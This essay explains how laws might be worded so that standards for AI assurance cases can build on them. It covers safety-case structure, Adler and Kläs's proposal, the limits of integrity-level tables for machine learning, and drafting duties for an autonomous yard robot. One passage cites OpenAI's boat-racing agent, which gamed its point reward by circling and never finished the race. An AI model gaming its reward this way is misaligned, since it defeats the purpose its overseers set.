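# How Laws Can Be Worded So That Standards for AI Assurance Cases Can Be Built on Them

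## Assurance cases, legal duties and technical standards

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that a system satisfies a claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers and regulators usually call it a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had long meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases emerged as an alternative and are now common in aviation and nuclear power.

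Many existing safety rules assume that a programmer wrote the software line by line, which raises doubts about how well they suit artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs (also spelled Klaes), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, recommended that legal requirements for AI focus on the claims essential for safety, so that standards for assurance cases can build on those requirements.

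### The parts of an assurance case

The usual reference for the vocabulary is the 15026 series, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and IEEE, an association of engineers. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part on assurance cases, defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact containing a "convincing and sound argument for a claim", which must draw on tangible evidence and apply in a given context. "Sound" has the same meaning as in logic, where an argument is sound if its premises are true and the conclusion necessarily follows from them.

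A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. According to the final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary part of the series, a full claim also gives the limits within which the property must stay, the uncertainty allowed, the period for which the claim applies and any conditions on it. Examples in the 2022 part include that a memory board has a failure rate below 10⁻³ per year, and that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed. The second counts as a claim even though it has no number and its truth depends on what a group of people thinks.

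The top-level claim is the statement that the whole case is meant to establish. Sub-claims are narrower statements that support a higher claim and need support themselves. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes each step of the argument as a conditional: the higher claim holds if the sub-claims and certain assumptions hold. Claims that are not broken down further need evidence, such as a test result, an inspection report, a simulation or an audit. ISO/IEC/IEEE require each item of evidence to come with its scope of application, its uncertainty and its own assumptions.

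No one can promise soundness, in the strict sense, for a complicated machine in a changing environment. The 2022 standard allows for this by having authors claim only as much confidence as the argument supports and leaving readers to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. It also sets no requirements for the quality of an assurance case's contents, so a poor argument with the right structure can conform.

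### A worked example

An article by Adler and Kläs for KAN, the German commission for occupational health and safety and standardisation, gives a very small example of an assurance case. In the example, a product is safe because its electrical hazard is under control. The hazard is under control because the power cable is undamaged, and the cable is undamaged because its insulation is adequate. Adler and Kläs add two sample assumptions, that the user has experience and that electrical currents stay below a certain level, but they don't tie either to a particular step. The table shows these assumptions where they seem to fit and adds the other conditions that a reviewer would probably ask about.

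| Claim | Support offered | The step holds only if |
|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | The electrical hazard is under control | There is no other hazard, or other branches of the argument deal with it |
| The electrical hazard is under control | The power cable is undamaged | Currents stay below a certain level, and the user has experience with such equipment |
| The power cable is undamaged | Its insulation is adequate | Nobody cuts, crushes or overheats the cable beyond what the insulation can bear |
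| The insulation is adequate | Test results | The tested cables are like the cables on sale |

Suppose the manufacturer has so far sold the product to electricians and now wants to sell it to households. The cable and its test results are the same, but the assumption about the user is now false, so the second step of the argument fails. The manufacturer can add a protective device, argue that inexperienced users are also safe, or keep the product off the consumer market. Assumptions about the environment work the same way. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine by their body heat. The argument assumes that this heat reaches the sensor. Heavy clothing could block it, so the manufacturer may have to turn the assumption into a condition of use by restricting what people wear in the area.

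The top-level claim also depends on who makes it. A component supplier makes a claim about the safety properties of that component. The manufacturer claims that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the company operating the system claims that it is acceptably safe as actually used on its own site. A law that requires "an assurance case" without naming the responsible party would therefore leave open what the case has to prove.

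### Risk assessments, technical files and checklists

Much of the content of a company's other safety documents can be used in an assurance case. In a risk assessment of the electrical product, an engineer would identify how it could injure someone and estimate how likely and how severe each injury is. The assurance case uses those findings as evidence, and must also explain why the list of hazards is complete enough and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues see this explanation as a main benefit of safety cases, because developers and outside reviewers can more easily spot the weak points of a risk assessment when the reasoning is written out.

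A technical file is the collection of documents, such as drawings, parts lists, test reports and instructions, that a manufacturer keeps to show authorities how a product was designed and tested. It may contain all the evidence that the assurance case cites and still lack the argument. Adler and Klaes point out that, with safety standards in general, an auditor can check all the required documents while the reason why they demonstrate safety stays implicit. This does little harm as long as the standard's assumptions remain true. Their counterexample is ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its requirements do not sufficiently cover functions that must interpret a complex traffic situation, so standards bodies had to develop a second document, ISO/PAS 21448, for the limits of such functions.

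With a compliance checklist, an inspector checks whether the developer has taken certain steps, such as using cable with the specified insulation. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case, by contrast, has to be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough in a given setting. Showing that the design follows a standard, or that the system was tested with the best available technique, is not sufficient by itself. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that checklists require less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper. Two inspectors with the same list should also reach the same answer, whereas objective criteria for accepting an assurance case were still an open problem when Adler and Klaes discussed the idea with industry, insurers and standards bodies.

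### Who makes statutes, secondary legislation and standards

Legislatures make statutes. The UK Parliament passes Acts, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member governments) adopt EU regulations and directives, and the US Congress and state legislatures pass laws. A statute can place obligations on people or organisations, and courts can enforce them. Secondary legislation is also binding, but a minister, the European Commission or a government agency writes it, within the powers that a statute grants. It usually contains the detail that a legislature lacks the time and expertise to settle.

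Technical standards come from outside government. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, whose experts draft the texts in technical committees. IEEE relies on unpaid volunteers and a consensus procedure, and it does not independently verify the information in its standards. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract gives them force. In Europe, this happens mainly through the presumption of conformity, under which firms that follow certain standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. On the cover of the 2025 vocabulary draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE remind reviewers that national regulations may one day refer to the text.

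The difference in authority explains much of the difference in detail. A committee of electrical engineers is well placed to say how to test insulation, but it has much less authority to decide how many electric shocks a society should tolerate. Even ISO/IEC/IEEE, which write engineering standards, define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context on the basis of "the current values of society". Legislators can answer to voters for how much risk they accept, but few of them could write the test method. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore proposes an amended legal requirement only if alternatives such as guidance, a voluntary industry code or a British Standard could not protect people adequately.

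Speed of revision is less clear-cut than people often assume. The best-known evidence that law is slow to change comes from the Robens Report of 1972, an official review of British workplace safety. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the review found nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 subordinate instruments under them. Getting a regulation from first draft onto the books took five years on average, and one took fifteen. The report concluded that keeping so much detailed law up to date with technology was an increasingly hopeless task.

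Standards can be just as slow to change as statutes, though. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), the first edition of the part on assurance cases, was not replaced until 2022. ISO/IEC/IEEE published the current vocabulary in December 2025, six years after the previous edition. The advantage of a standard is that a committee can change a test method without reopening the political bargain in a statute. AI methods can change several times in six years, so some of the detail will probably go out of date whether it is in a statute or a standard.

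### Goal-setting and prescriptive requirements

Laws can also word an obligation either as a goal-setting requirement, which states the result to be achieved and leaves the means open, or as a prescriptive requirement, which states the means. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a paper for the British government, uses driving as an example. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is prescriptive, while a duty not to drive faster than is prudent in all the circumstances is goal-setting.

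With the speed limit, the drafters decide in advance what safe driving means, so the driver watches the speedometer and a camera can enforce the rule. The limit doesn't take into account whether 70 is a sensible speed in fog. The duty of prudence leaves that decision to the driver, and a police officer who disagrees must defend a judgement rather than cite a speed reading. Decker also describes a third approach, management-based regulation, which obliges firms to plan for safety and to follow their plans. Inspectors then assess the plan and whether the firm follows it, but not the outcome. The distinction matters for assurance cases because a duty to write one is a duty to produce a document, which is different from a duty to be safe.

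After the Robens Report, Britain based its general workplace safety law on goals. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets out what employers and others must achieve without telling them how, and requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The reasoning, according to HSE, is that "those who create risks are best placed to control them". However, HSE explains that the law sets specific requirements for some higher-risk activities and substances, and that some work needs the regulator's consent.

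It is hard to say how much better goals work than rules. Ashton reports one of the findings that impressed the Robens committee: five in six of the accidents that employers had to report under the Factories Act involved no breach of a specific regulation. This suggests that detailed rules were missing most of what went wrong, but the figure leaves out the accidents those rules prevented. Goal-based regulation has also been linked to failures. Decker cites New Zealand, where critics partly blame goal-based building rules for leaks that affected some 42,000 homes at an estimated cost of $11.3 billion. He finds little systematic evidence comparing the two approaches, and he notes that nearly every real regime mixes them.

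The two kinds of wording affect different levels of an assurance case. A prescriptive rule on the thickness of cable insulation settles something near the bottom of the electrical example, while a duty to make the product safe settles only the top-level claim. The existing ISO/IEC/IEEE standard leaves room for a legislature to set that claim, because it does not restrict the choice and expressly allows an approval authority, which may be a government body, to make it. But if the law requires only that the product be "safe", the manufacturer must decide how much risk is low enough, whereas specifying the insulation fixes part of the manufacturer's argument, whether or not it suits the product. There are many options between these extremes, and the question is which parts of an assurance case the law should fix, which a standard should fix, and which lawmakers and standards bodies should leave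 to the developer.

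## The proposal to put the top-level claims in the law

In a 2022 article for KAN, Adler and Kläs recommended that lawmakers focus on the claims essential for safety, which usually stand at the top level of an assurance case. Requirements at lower levels may play no part in a valid safety argument for a particular product. A manufacturer who has to meet them may have to give up a suitable design or pay for measures that don't improve safety. Their first two recommendations were that regulators and standards bodies agree on what "AI system" and "autonomous system" mean, and that research into assurance cases get more support, with the researchers taking part in standardisation.

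The article gives no example of a legal requirement worded in this way. The longer paper that Adler and Klaes wrote in the same year gives more of the reasoning, and both texts draw on the German research project ExamAI.

### The ExamAI project

According to KAN's *ExamAI*, a short notice about the final report, the project ran from March 2020 to November 2021. It dealt with AI in factories where people work alongside machines, and in software for recruiting and managing staff. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's informatics society, led the project, with Fraunhofer IESE, two universities and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung as partners. The federal labour ministry funded it.

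*KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen* (2021), the policy paper on assurance cases by the think tank's Leonie Beining, lists 20 outside experts who contributed through interviews or a project workshop, without separating the two groups. Twelve worked for testing organisations such as DEKRA and the TÜV AI Lab, standards and occupational safety bodies such as KAN, or public authorities. Five came from companies, including IBM, Continental and the sensor maker Sick. The rest represented two industry associations and the trade union IG Metall. Beining notes that the paper does not necessarily reflect the experts' views.

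At the workshop, Adler and Klaes presented the problem and offered assurance cases as the solution. They report that the discussion was largely about obstacles. Auditors had no agreed criteria for accepting a case, and the guidelines on how to structure one differed. Companies worried about their trade secrets, because the supplier, manufacturer and operator of a machine would have to work on one connected argument. A supplier could hide the details of its part, but then the other firms couldn't check it for mistakes. Participants also mentioned the cost of the approach and the shortage of people able to carry it out.

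The project made three recommendations. The first was that governments should fund experimental spaces where companies can try out assurance cases on real products, since the first ones are expensive and may show that a product isn't feasible. The second was that governments should support standardisation, especially for small firms and research institutes that can't easily spare the staff. The third was that safety engineers should rely less on checklists and machine-learning developers should learn how safety engineering works. The final report, Gesellschaft für Informatik's *ExamAI*, lists building knowledge and skills as a separate, fourth recommendation.

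None of these recommendations concerns the wording of a statute. Adler and Kläs themselves proposed putting the essential claims in the law, and the workshop is not evidence that testing bodies, unions or manufacturers supported the idea.

### Why tables of safety measures fail for machine learning

The proposal addresses a problem in functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with whether a control system does its protective job. A typical protective device is a light barrier that shuts a machine down when someone reaches into it. Under IEC 61508, the basic international standard in this field, engineers first rate the risk that would exist if the device failed, which gives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. They then consult tables that list suitable measures for that level at each step of software development. Different combinations of measures can satisfy the same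 level, so engineers have some choice.

The measures are designed for software written by people. One of them is code review, in which colleagues read a program to find mistakes, and Beining points out that it doesn't suit AI. A neural network that recognises workers in camera images contains no readable rule about what a worker looks like. Developers produce the network by choosing data, then training and testing a model, and the existing tables don't cover those steps.

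Standards bodies could write new tables of measures for machine learning. Adler and Klaes find two difficulties with this option. At any given level, the new measures should be as effective for machine learning as the old ones are for programmed software. But the standards never state how effective the old ones have to be, so a committee would have no stated level of effectiveness to match. The standards do set a target failure probability for each level, but engineers apply it only to random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that it comes from a mistake in development rather than from chance, and they give no number for it.

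The other difficulty, if the committee borrows the hardware targets, is that machine-learning models may not be able to meet them. At SIL 4, the highest level, the target is 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the protective function has to act. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate of machine-learning models on common tasks at 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. In 100,000 demands, the target would allow one to ten failures, while models with those error rates would misclassify 100 to 10,000 cases.

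These figures date from 2022, and Adler and Klaes cite no study for the range of error rates. They also chose the strictest of the four levels, so the gap is narrower for less critical functions. A misclassified image does not necessarily cause an accident, because a camera takes many images of the same person and a second sensor may catch what the camera misses. The comparison shows that a machine-learning model alone could not meet the highest target in 2022, but it doesn't rule out that a whole machine containing such a model could be safe enough.

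Better models would narrow the gap, but someone would still have to demonstrate the improvement. To be 95% confident that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives a reason to doubt that they will. He argues that nobody can assume that a deep neural network works well within known bounds and badly outside them, and calls for tests on data unlike the data it normally meets. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough when the required confidence is very high. Assurance then also requires a thorough understanding of the system's internal design and operation, which developers of neural networks largely lack.

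Not everyone has rejected integrity levels, however. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that estimates which SIL a system using AI can achieve. ISO and IEC have also finished a technical report on functional safety and AI. Adler and Klaes, who saw it in preparation, thought it was heading towards a rule-based approach. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). McDermid and Jia argue in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* that established safety and software engineering remains relevant to machine learning and can be combined with newer methods. The objection is therefore to relying on the tables alone, and a manufacturer could still use much of what they contain as evidence in an assurance case.

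### The argument and its premises

Adler and Kläs don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it seems to rest on three premises:

1. Sound safety arguments differ from one system to another.
2. A detailed legal requirement is justified only if every sound argument depends on it.
3. The high-level claims stay the same across systems.

It would follow that the law should set the high-level claims and leave the rest to standards and manufacturers. They come closest to omitting the second premise, writing only that lower-level requirements "may present problems". That is much weaker, but a general preference for claims over details needs something like the second premise.

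Different mobile robots can need different safety arguments. A simple robot makes an emergency stop when a person gets too close, so its manufacturer has to show that the sensor detects people and that the brakes work in time. A more advanced robot steers around the person, so its manufacturer has to show that the robot can predict where people will walk and can cope with someone stepping out from behind a shelf. A law that required every robot to stop whenever a person came near would change little for the first manufacturer, but the second would have to disable the feature that made its robot useful, even if steering around people was just as safe.

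Arguments vary less in older technologies. Beining notes that the people who wrote the established safety standards could draw on years of experience with building and using machines safely. By the time a committee specifies how thick a cable's insulation must be, most sound arguments about cables already include that step. Arguments about AI may vary partly because people have so little experience with it. If so, they will vary less as engineers learn which methods work.

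The premise about detailed requirements is the weakest of the three. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a detailed rule, such as a speed limit, can be worth having even when it catches some harmless conduct, because people can follow it more easily than a broad duty and police can enforce it more consistently. A detailed rule can also help inspectors without being part of any safety argument. Keeping test records for ten years doesn't make a robot safer, but it lets an authority check the manufacturer's claims after an accident.

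The main subject of *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives Adler and Kläs better support. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the lawmaker's purpose. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for that purpose, such as a speed limit. The name comes from AI research, where OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points instead of for winning. The program learned to circle, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

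US export controls on supercomputers ran into a similar problem. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could keep that computing power from those countries. The government nevertheless kept this measure until 2006.

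Congress made a different mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. It expected digital tape recorders to become common and defined the recordings covered by the Act to exclude those on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the Act did not apply, though it acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

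Proxies are likely to go out of date even faster in AI. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard collection fell from $1,000 to $5. A rule that uses computing power as a proxy for danger will therefore tend to miss capable models trained with little computing power. However, the Institute for Law & AI chose its cases to illustrate the problem, and it acknowledges that it made no in-depth comparison with rules outside emerging technology. Its cases show how detailed rules fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

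A weaker version of the premise holds up. Lawmakers should fix a detail only if the gain in certainty and enforcement outweighs the loss of the safe designs it rules out, and with AI they should expect that balance to change. The Institute's own remedies include stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it fast. It cites the US Commerce Department, which in October 2023 extended its export controls to chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the earlier version. The department put the new rule into effect within a week. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues the opposite, that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. A statute confined to high-level claims should appeal to both sides, because less of it can go out of date. But standards bodies would then have to do the updating, and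 they left the first edition of the international standard on assurance cases in place for eleven years.

The last premise is that high-level claims are stable. "The machine is acceptably safe for its intended use" is a suitable top-level claim for a forklift or a surgical robot, and will probably remain one. But the claim is stable partly because it leaves so much open, including how much remaining risk is acceptable. Broad wording can work in law. The Sherman Antitrust Act declares any contract or combination in restraint of trade illegal, and American courts have spent more than a century working out what that covers. But it can also cause serious problems. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this covered people who checked social media at work against company policy, and prosecutors brought such cases before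 courts narrowed the meaning.

A law also cannot consist only of claims, because it has to define the products it covers. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars. It defined artificial intelligence as using computers to enable a machine to "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", and an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition. A perfectly worded safety claim would not have prevented this, which is a good reason to take the KAN article's first recommendation, on consistent definitions, as seriously as the one on claims.

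### Fixing the first steps of the argument

A legislature that took the recommendation literally might require only that manufacturers develop an assurance case and have it audited. In 2022, Adler and Klaes knew of no AI regulation, not even the draft of the EU's AI Act, that considered assurance cases. They suspected one reason was that such a requirement would be too generic.

They suggest two ways to make it more concrete. One is to add a framework for developing and auditing the cases, such as the one the British organisation Zenzic published for trials of automated vehicles. They call this only a partial answer, because Zenzic's framework defines how to assess a case but not when to accept it. The other is for the law to set the first steps of the reasoning. Legislators would state the top-level claim, decide which narrower claims must hold for it to be true, and make those the legal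 requirements. Manufacturers would still choose how to support those claims.

The structure Adler and Klaes propose for arguing that machine learning is safe gives an idea of what such a law could contain, though they don't draft one. The manufacturer first shows that conventional software could hardly replace the learned model. It then shows that the design limits the harm when the model is wrong, for example by checking whether the model's outputs are plausible. After that, it has to support the claim that each learned model is itself sufficiently safe. This claim has two parts, that the manufacturer has made critical failures as unlikely as is reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability meets a numerical target. The manufacturer supports the first part with how it specified, built, analysed and operated the model, and the second with how it specified, tested and operated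 it.

If a legislature put these claims in a statute, developers and auditors would know much better what they had to show. The legislature would also be vouching that a system is safe if the narrower claims are true. If it had overlooked a necessary claim, every developer could comply and leave the same gap.

A fixed step can also exclude a useful product. Beining mentions cameras that use AI to notice when workers disable the conventional safety devices on a robot. Factories currently tolerate that risk. A camera that caught nine attempts out of ten would fail any strict numerical target, yet the factory would be safer with it, provided that nobody removed another protection or became careless because of it. A sound argument for the camera would be based on comparing the factory with and without it. A law that required the target would therefore repeat, at a higher level, the mistake Adler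 and Kläs see in detailed requirements. Legislators take less risk when they fix steps that nearly every sound argument shares, such as that the manufacturer has identified the hazards and brought each under control.

### Cost and expertise

Adler and Klaes answer the objection that checklists are cheaper by arguing that an assurance case can also save money, because the manufacturer spends effort only on what contributes to safety. Neither they nor Beining give figures. Beining expects development to become considerably more laborious, since firms will have to set up new processes and train staff, and she expects small manufacturers to find this hardest. Her more modest and more convincing answer is that hardly any alternatives give an assessor enough information about safety-critical AI. A checklist saves money only if completing it shows that the product is safe, and nobody has yet agreed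 on such a list for machine learning.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. Building or auditing an assurance case for machine learning takes expertise in both safety engineering and data science. According to Adler and Klaes, both fields lack skilled workers, and people with a strong background in both are extremely rare. Beining doubts that auditors without clear criteria could spot the weaknesses in a case, and warns that reasoning that only looks conclusive might persuade them too easily. The authorities that check products already on the market were no better prepared. Beining cites a 2021 European Commission estimate that they would need only 1 to 25 more full-time posts to do their job under the planned AI rules.

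Adler and Klaes reply that manufacturers and auditors need guidance on what an assurance case for an autonomous machine should look like. According to Beining, a standard could list the aspects that every case must address, or it could set goals, such as demonstrating a certain error rate with a certain confidence, and describe acceptable ways of reaching them. Either would let the few available experts handle more cases. But she warns that once a standard exists, companies and auditors may treat the assurance case as routine paperwork and stop thinking hard about the system in front of them. If they did, the assurance case would become another, more expensive checklist. A law that leaves the details to standards can't prevent this through its wording alone, so much depends on auditors who are able and willing to reject a weak argument.

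### Principles first, rules later

Legal scholars have considered the same choice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. These roughly correspond to goal-setting and prescriptive requirements. They discuss the familiar trade-off between certainty and flexibility, and add that rules can encourage box-ticking and that principles suit cases where the regulator doesn't know which behaviour would best serve its aim. They treat principles and rules as ends of a scale and apply their framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluations and security controls, because the right degree of detail can differ between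 requirements.

They recommend that governments start mainly with principles but write some requirements as rules from the beginning. Regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build regulatory capacity. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time.

For the first years of regulation, this is close to what Adler and Kläs want. But they give no date or condition for moving details into the law, whereas Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more specific as knowledge grows. The second view fits the history of machinery better, because engineers eventually learned enough to write detailed requirements for many hazards. Those requirements need not be in a statute. Schuett and colleagues ask separately how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it, so a standards body or a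 regulator could supply the detail. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law should also create the institutions that generate rules, including regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete under government licence.

Schuett and colleagues also state the assumptions behind their advice. They assume that people understand the risks poorly, that the risks change fast and that many safety practices are still new. They assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They write that anyone who rejects these assumptions may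 have reason to prefer more rules.

Most of the assumptions also hold for the factory machines Adler and Kläs had in mind, but the one about legal uncertainty doesn't. A leading AI company can employ lawyers and safety researchers to work out what "safe and secure" requires. A small manufacturer of driverless forklifts would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as its auditors. If the statute contained only the top-level claim, this manufacturer would need a usable standard by the time the duty took effect. Without one, it would probably keep the product off the market or pay a consultant to write an assurance case that nobody in the company fully understood.

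## Wording a duty that an assurance case can answer

Suppose a manufacturer builds a robot that carries pallets across an open yard between two warehouses. Warehouse staff and lorry drivers cross the yard on foot at all hours and in all weathers. The robot has a camera and a machine-learning model that detects people, and it brakes when somebody is in its way. A legislature that wanted to regulate this robot might consider two short clauses:

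> Clause A: The manufacturer must fit every outdoor mobile robot with a laser scanner that detects a person ten metres away.
>
> Clause B: The manufacturer must ensure that every outdoor mobile robot is safe.

An inspector could check clause A in minutes. But a robot at walking pace needs far less than ten metres to stop, and a loaded one travelling at 30 kilometres per hour might need almost twenty. A manufacturer could also comply by fitting a scanner that was not connected to the brakes. Adler and Kläs object to this kind of detailed requirement.

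Clause B rules out no sensible design, but it barely specifies what the manufacturer must show. The manufacturer could show that the robot is safe in a dry yard at noon, and a customer could then run it in sleet at six on a January morning. Before writing a test method for clause B, a standards committee would have to decide how many injuries "safe" allows.

### What the clause has to settle

Standards writers can build on a clause once the law specifies who owes the duty, which system it covers, what property the system must have, where it will operate, how much risk may remain, when the proof is due, and what happens after a change. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which governs self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, addresses all of these but leaves some details to ministers.

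| Element | Automated Vehicles Act | Yard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | An "authorised self-driving entity" for each vehicle | The manufacturer |
| System | The vehicle, with the features that let it drive itself | The whole robot, including its camera, model and brakes |
| Property | It can travel autonomously, "safely and legally" | It detects people in time to stop |
| Operating context | The locations and circumstances in the authorisation | A yard open to people on foot, with stated light, weather and ground |
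| Acceptance criterion | An "acceptably safe standard", judged with the help of a statement of safety principles | Still to be chosen |
| Moment of proof | Before the minister authorises the vehicle | Before the manufacturer supplies the robot |
| Upkeep | The entity answers for the vehicle's continuing to pass the test | For as long as the robot is in use, and before any change that matters |

The Act requires the minister to make rules under which every authorised vehicle has a responsible entity at all times. The rules should ensure that this entity is of good repute, financially sound and competent, and a public register records its name. The duty-holder is therefore known before any crash, and nobody has to work out afterwards whether to pursue the carmaker, the software company or the fleet owner.

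A law covering the yard should define the system more broadly than the AI model, even though the model is the new part. A model that detects every person is little use if the robot's brakes slip on wet concrete, and a mediocre model may be good enough if the robot moves slowly and has a second sensor.

The operating context is easy to abuse. *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by the consultancy NCC Group, warns that developers may choose the conditions that suit their business, and may play down a product's limits in marketing and then stress them after an accident. The manufacturer of the yard robot could declare that the robot works only in dry daylight among adults who stand upright. The resulting claim would be easy to prove but wouldn't describe a real yard. The essay suggests that regulators set minimum expectations, such as requiring a vehicle to cope with the vulnerable road users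 common in its declared area. NCC Group sells assurance services and would gain from stricter demands, but its argument doesn't rely on that interest.

The Act provides for upkeep by letting the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a requirement, commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test in all its authorised locations and circumstances. The minister can also suspend it on suspicion while investigating. A clause for machine learning also needs a trigger for new proof, because a manufacturer can retrain a model and send it to every robot overnight. The test results would then describe a model that none of the robots run, even though the casing and product name are unchanged.

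### Being safe, showing it and holding the document

Draft laws often fail to distinguish between a duty to be safe, a duty to show that one is safe and a duty to hold a document about it, although each makes different conduct punishable. Suppose Anna and Bert both manufacture yard robots. Anna's robot detects people reliably, but she never wrote down why anyone should believe that. Bert's robot misses people in heavy rain, but he has a well-presented assurance case whose tests all took place in summer.

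Under a duty to be safe, Bert is in breach and Anna is not. Britain's general workplace law imposes this kind of duty, and criminal sanctions back its main duties, according to Elliott and Appleby's *Legislation and proportionality*. The offence is exposing people to risk, so a prosecutor need not wait for an injury. But somebody has to discover the risk, and if it comes from a rare failure of a learned model, they may well discover it only when the robot hits someone.

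Under a duty to show safety, Anna is in breach until she produces an argument, and Bert is in breach only if an assessor notices that it never rained during his tests. The authority can act before the first robot reaches a yard, but the duty may keep a safe product off the market while its manufacturer gathers evidence.

International rules for driverless vehicles now contain such a duty. In June 2026 a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a regulation built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have audited safety management, use credible test environments and keep reporting on performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous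 Vehicles* (2026), a note from the law firm Sidley, describes a UN technical regulation on the same subject that took about ten years to finish. That regulation also emphasises the safety case and does not prescribe a single performance figure.

Under a duty to hold a document, Anna is in breach and Bert complies. This duty is attractive but also weak because an inspector can enforce it without knowing anything about cameras. It still supports the other two duties, since an authority can't assess reasoning that nobody has written down.

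A good clause contains all three duties in separate paragraphs, with the heaviest penalties for dangerous products and for false evidence. The Automated Vehicles Act allows regulations that require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the minister, so a named person answers for careless evidence. The duty to be safe should also continue after an authority has accepted the assurance case. Otherwise Bert could respond to an injured worker by arguing that the assessor also overlooked the missing rain.

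### Reasonably practicable

The acceptance criterion is the hardest part to word. British law usually requires employers and manufacturers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949, a case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The mine owner could decline a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

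Suppose a second camera would cost £500 per robot and prevent half of the remaining missed detections. Under the Edwards test, the manufacturer must fit it unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the injuries it would prevent. As cameras get cheaper, the test can come to require the second camera without any change to the statute. A standard could list the precautions a competent manufacturer should consider and describe how to weigh their costs against their benefits. The list would need frequent revision because precautions that were too expensive two years ago may now be ordinary.

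Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a manufacturer accused of doing too little must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof* records that an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government in February 1975 to move this burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. He argued that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their statutory duty.

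This is a good argument for writing an assurance case even where no law requires one. The 1974 Act already covers manufacturers of equipment for use at work, so it would apply to the yard robot in Britain. A manufacturer that had recorded why it rejected the second camera would have its defence ready. But section 40 only operates in a prosecution, so although it encourages firms to record their reasoning, it doesn't give any authority a chance to read it before the robot goes on sale.

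Elliott and Appleby give the Act much of the credit for a fall in deaths at work from more than 650 a year to fewer than 200, though they accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain also closed most of its coal mines in those decades, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the legal test.

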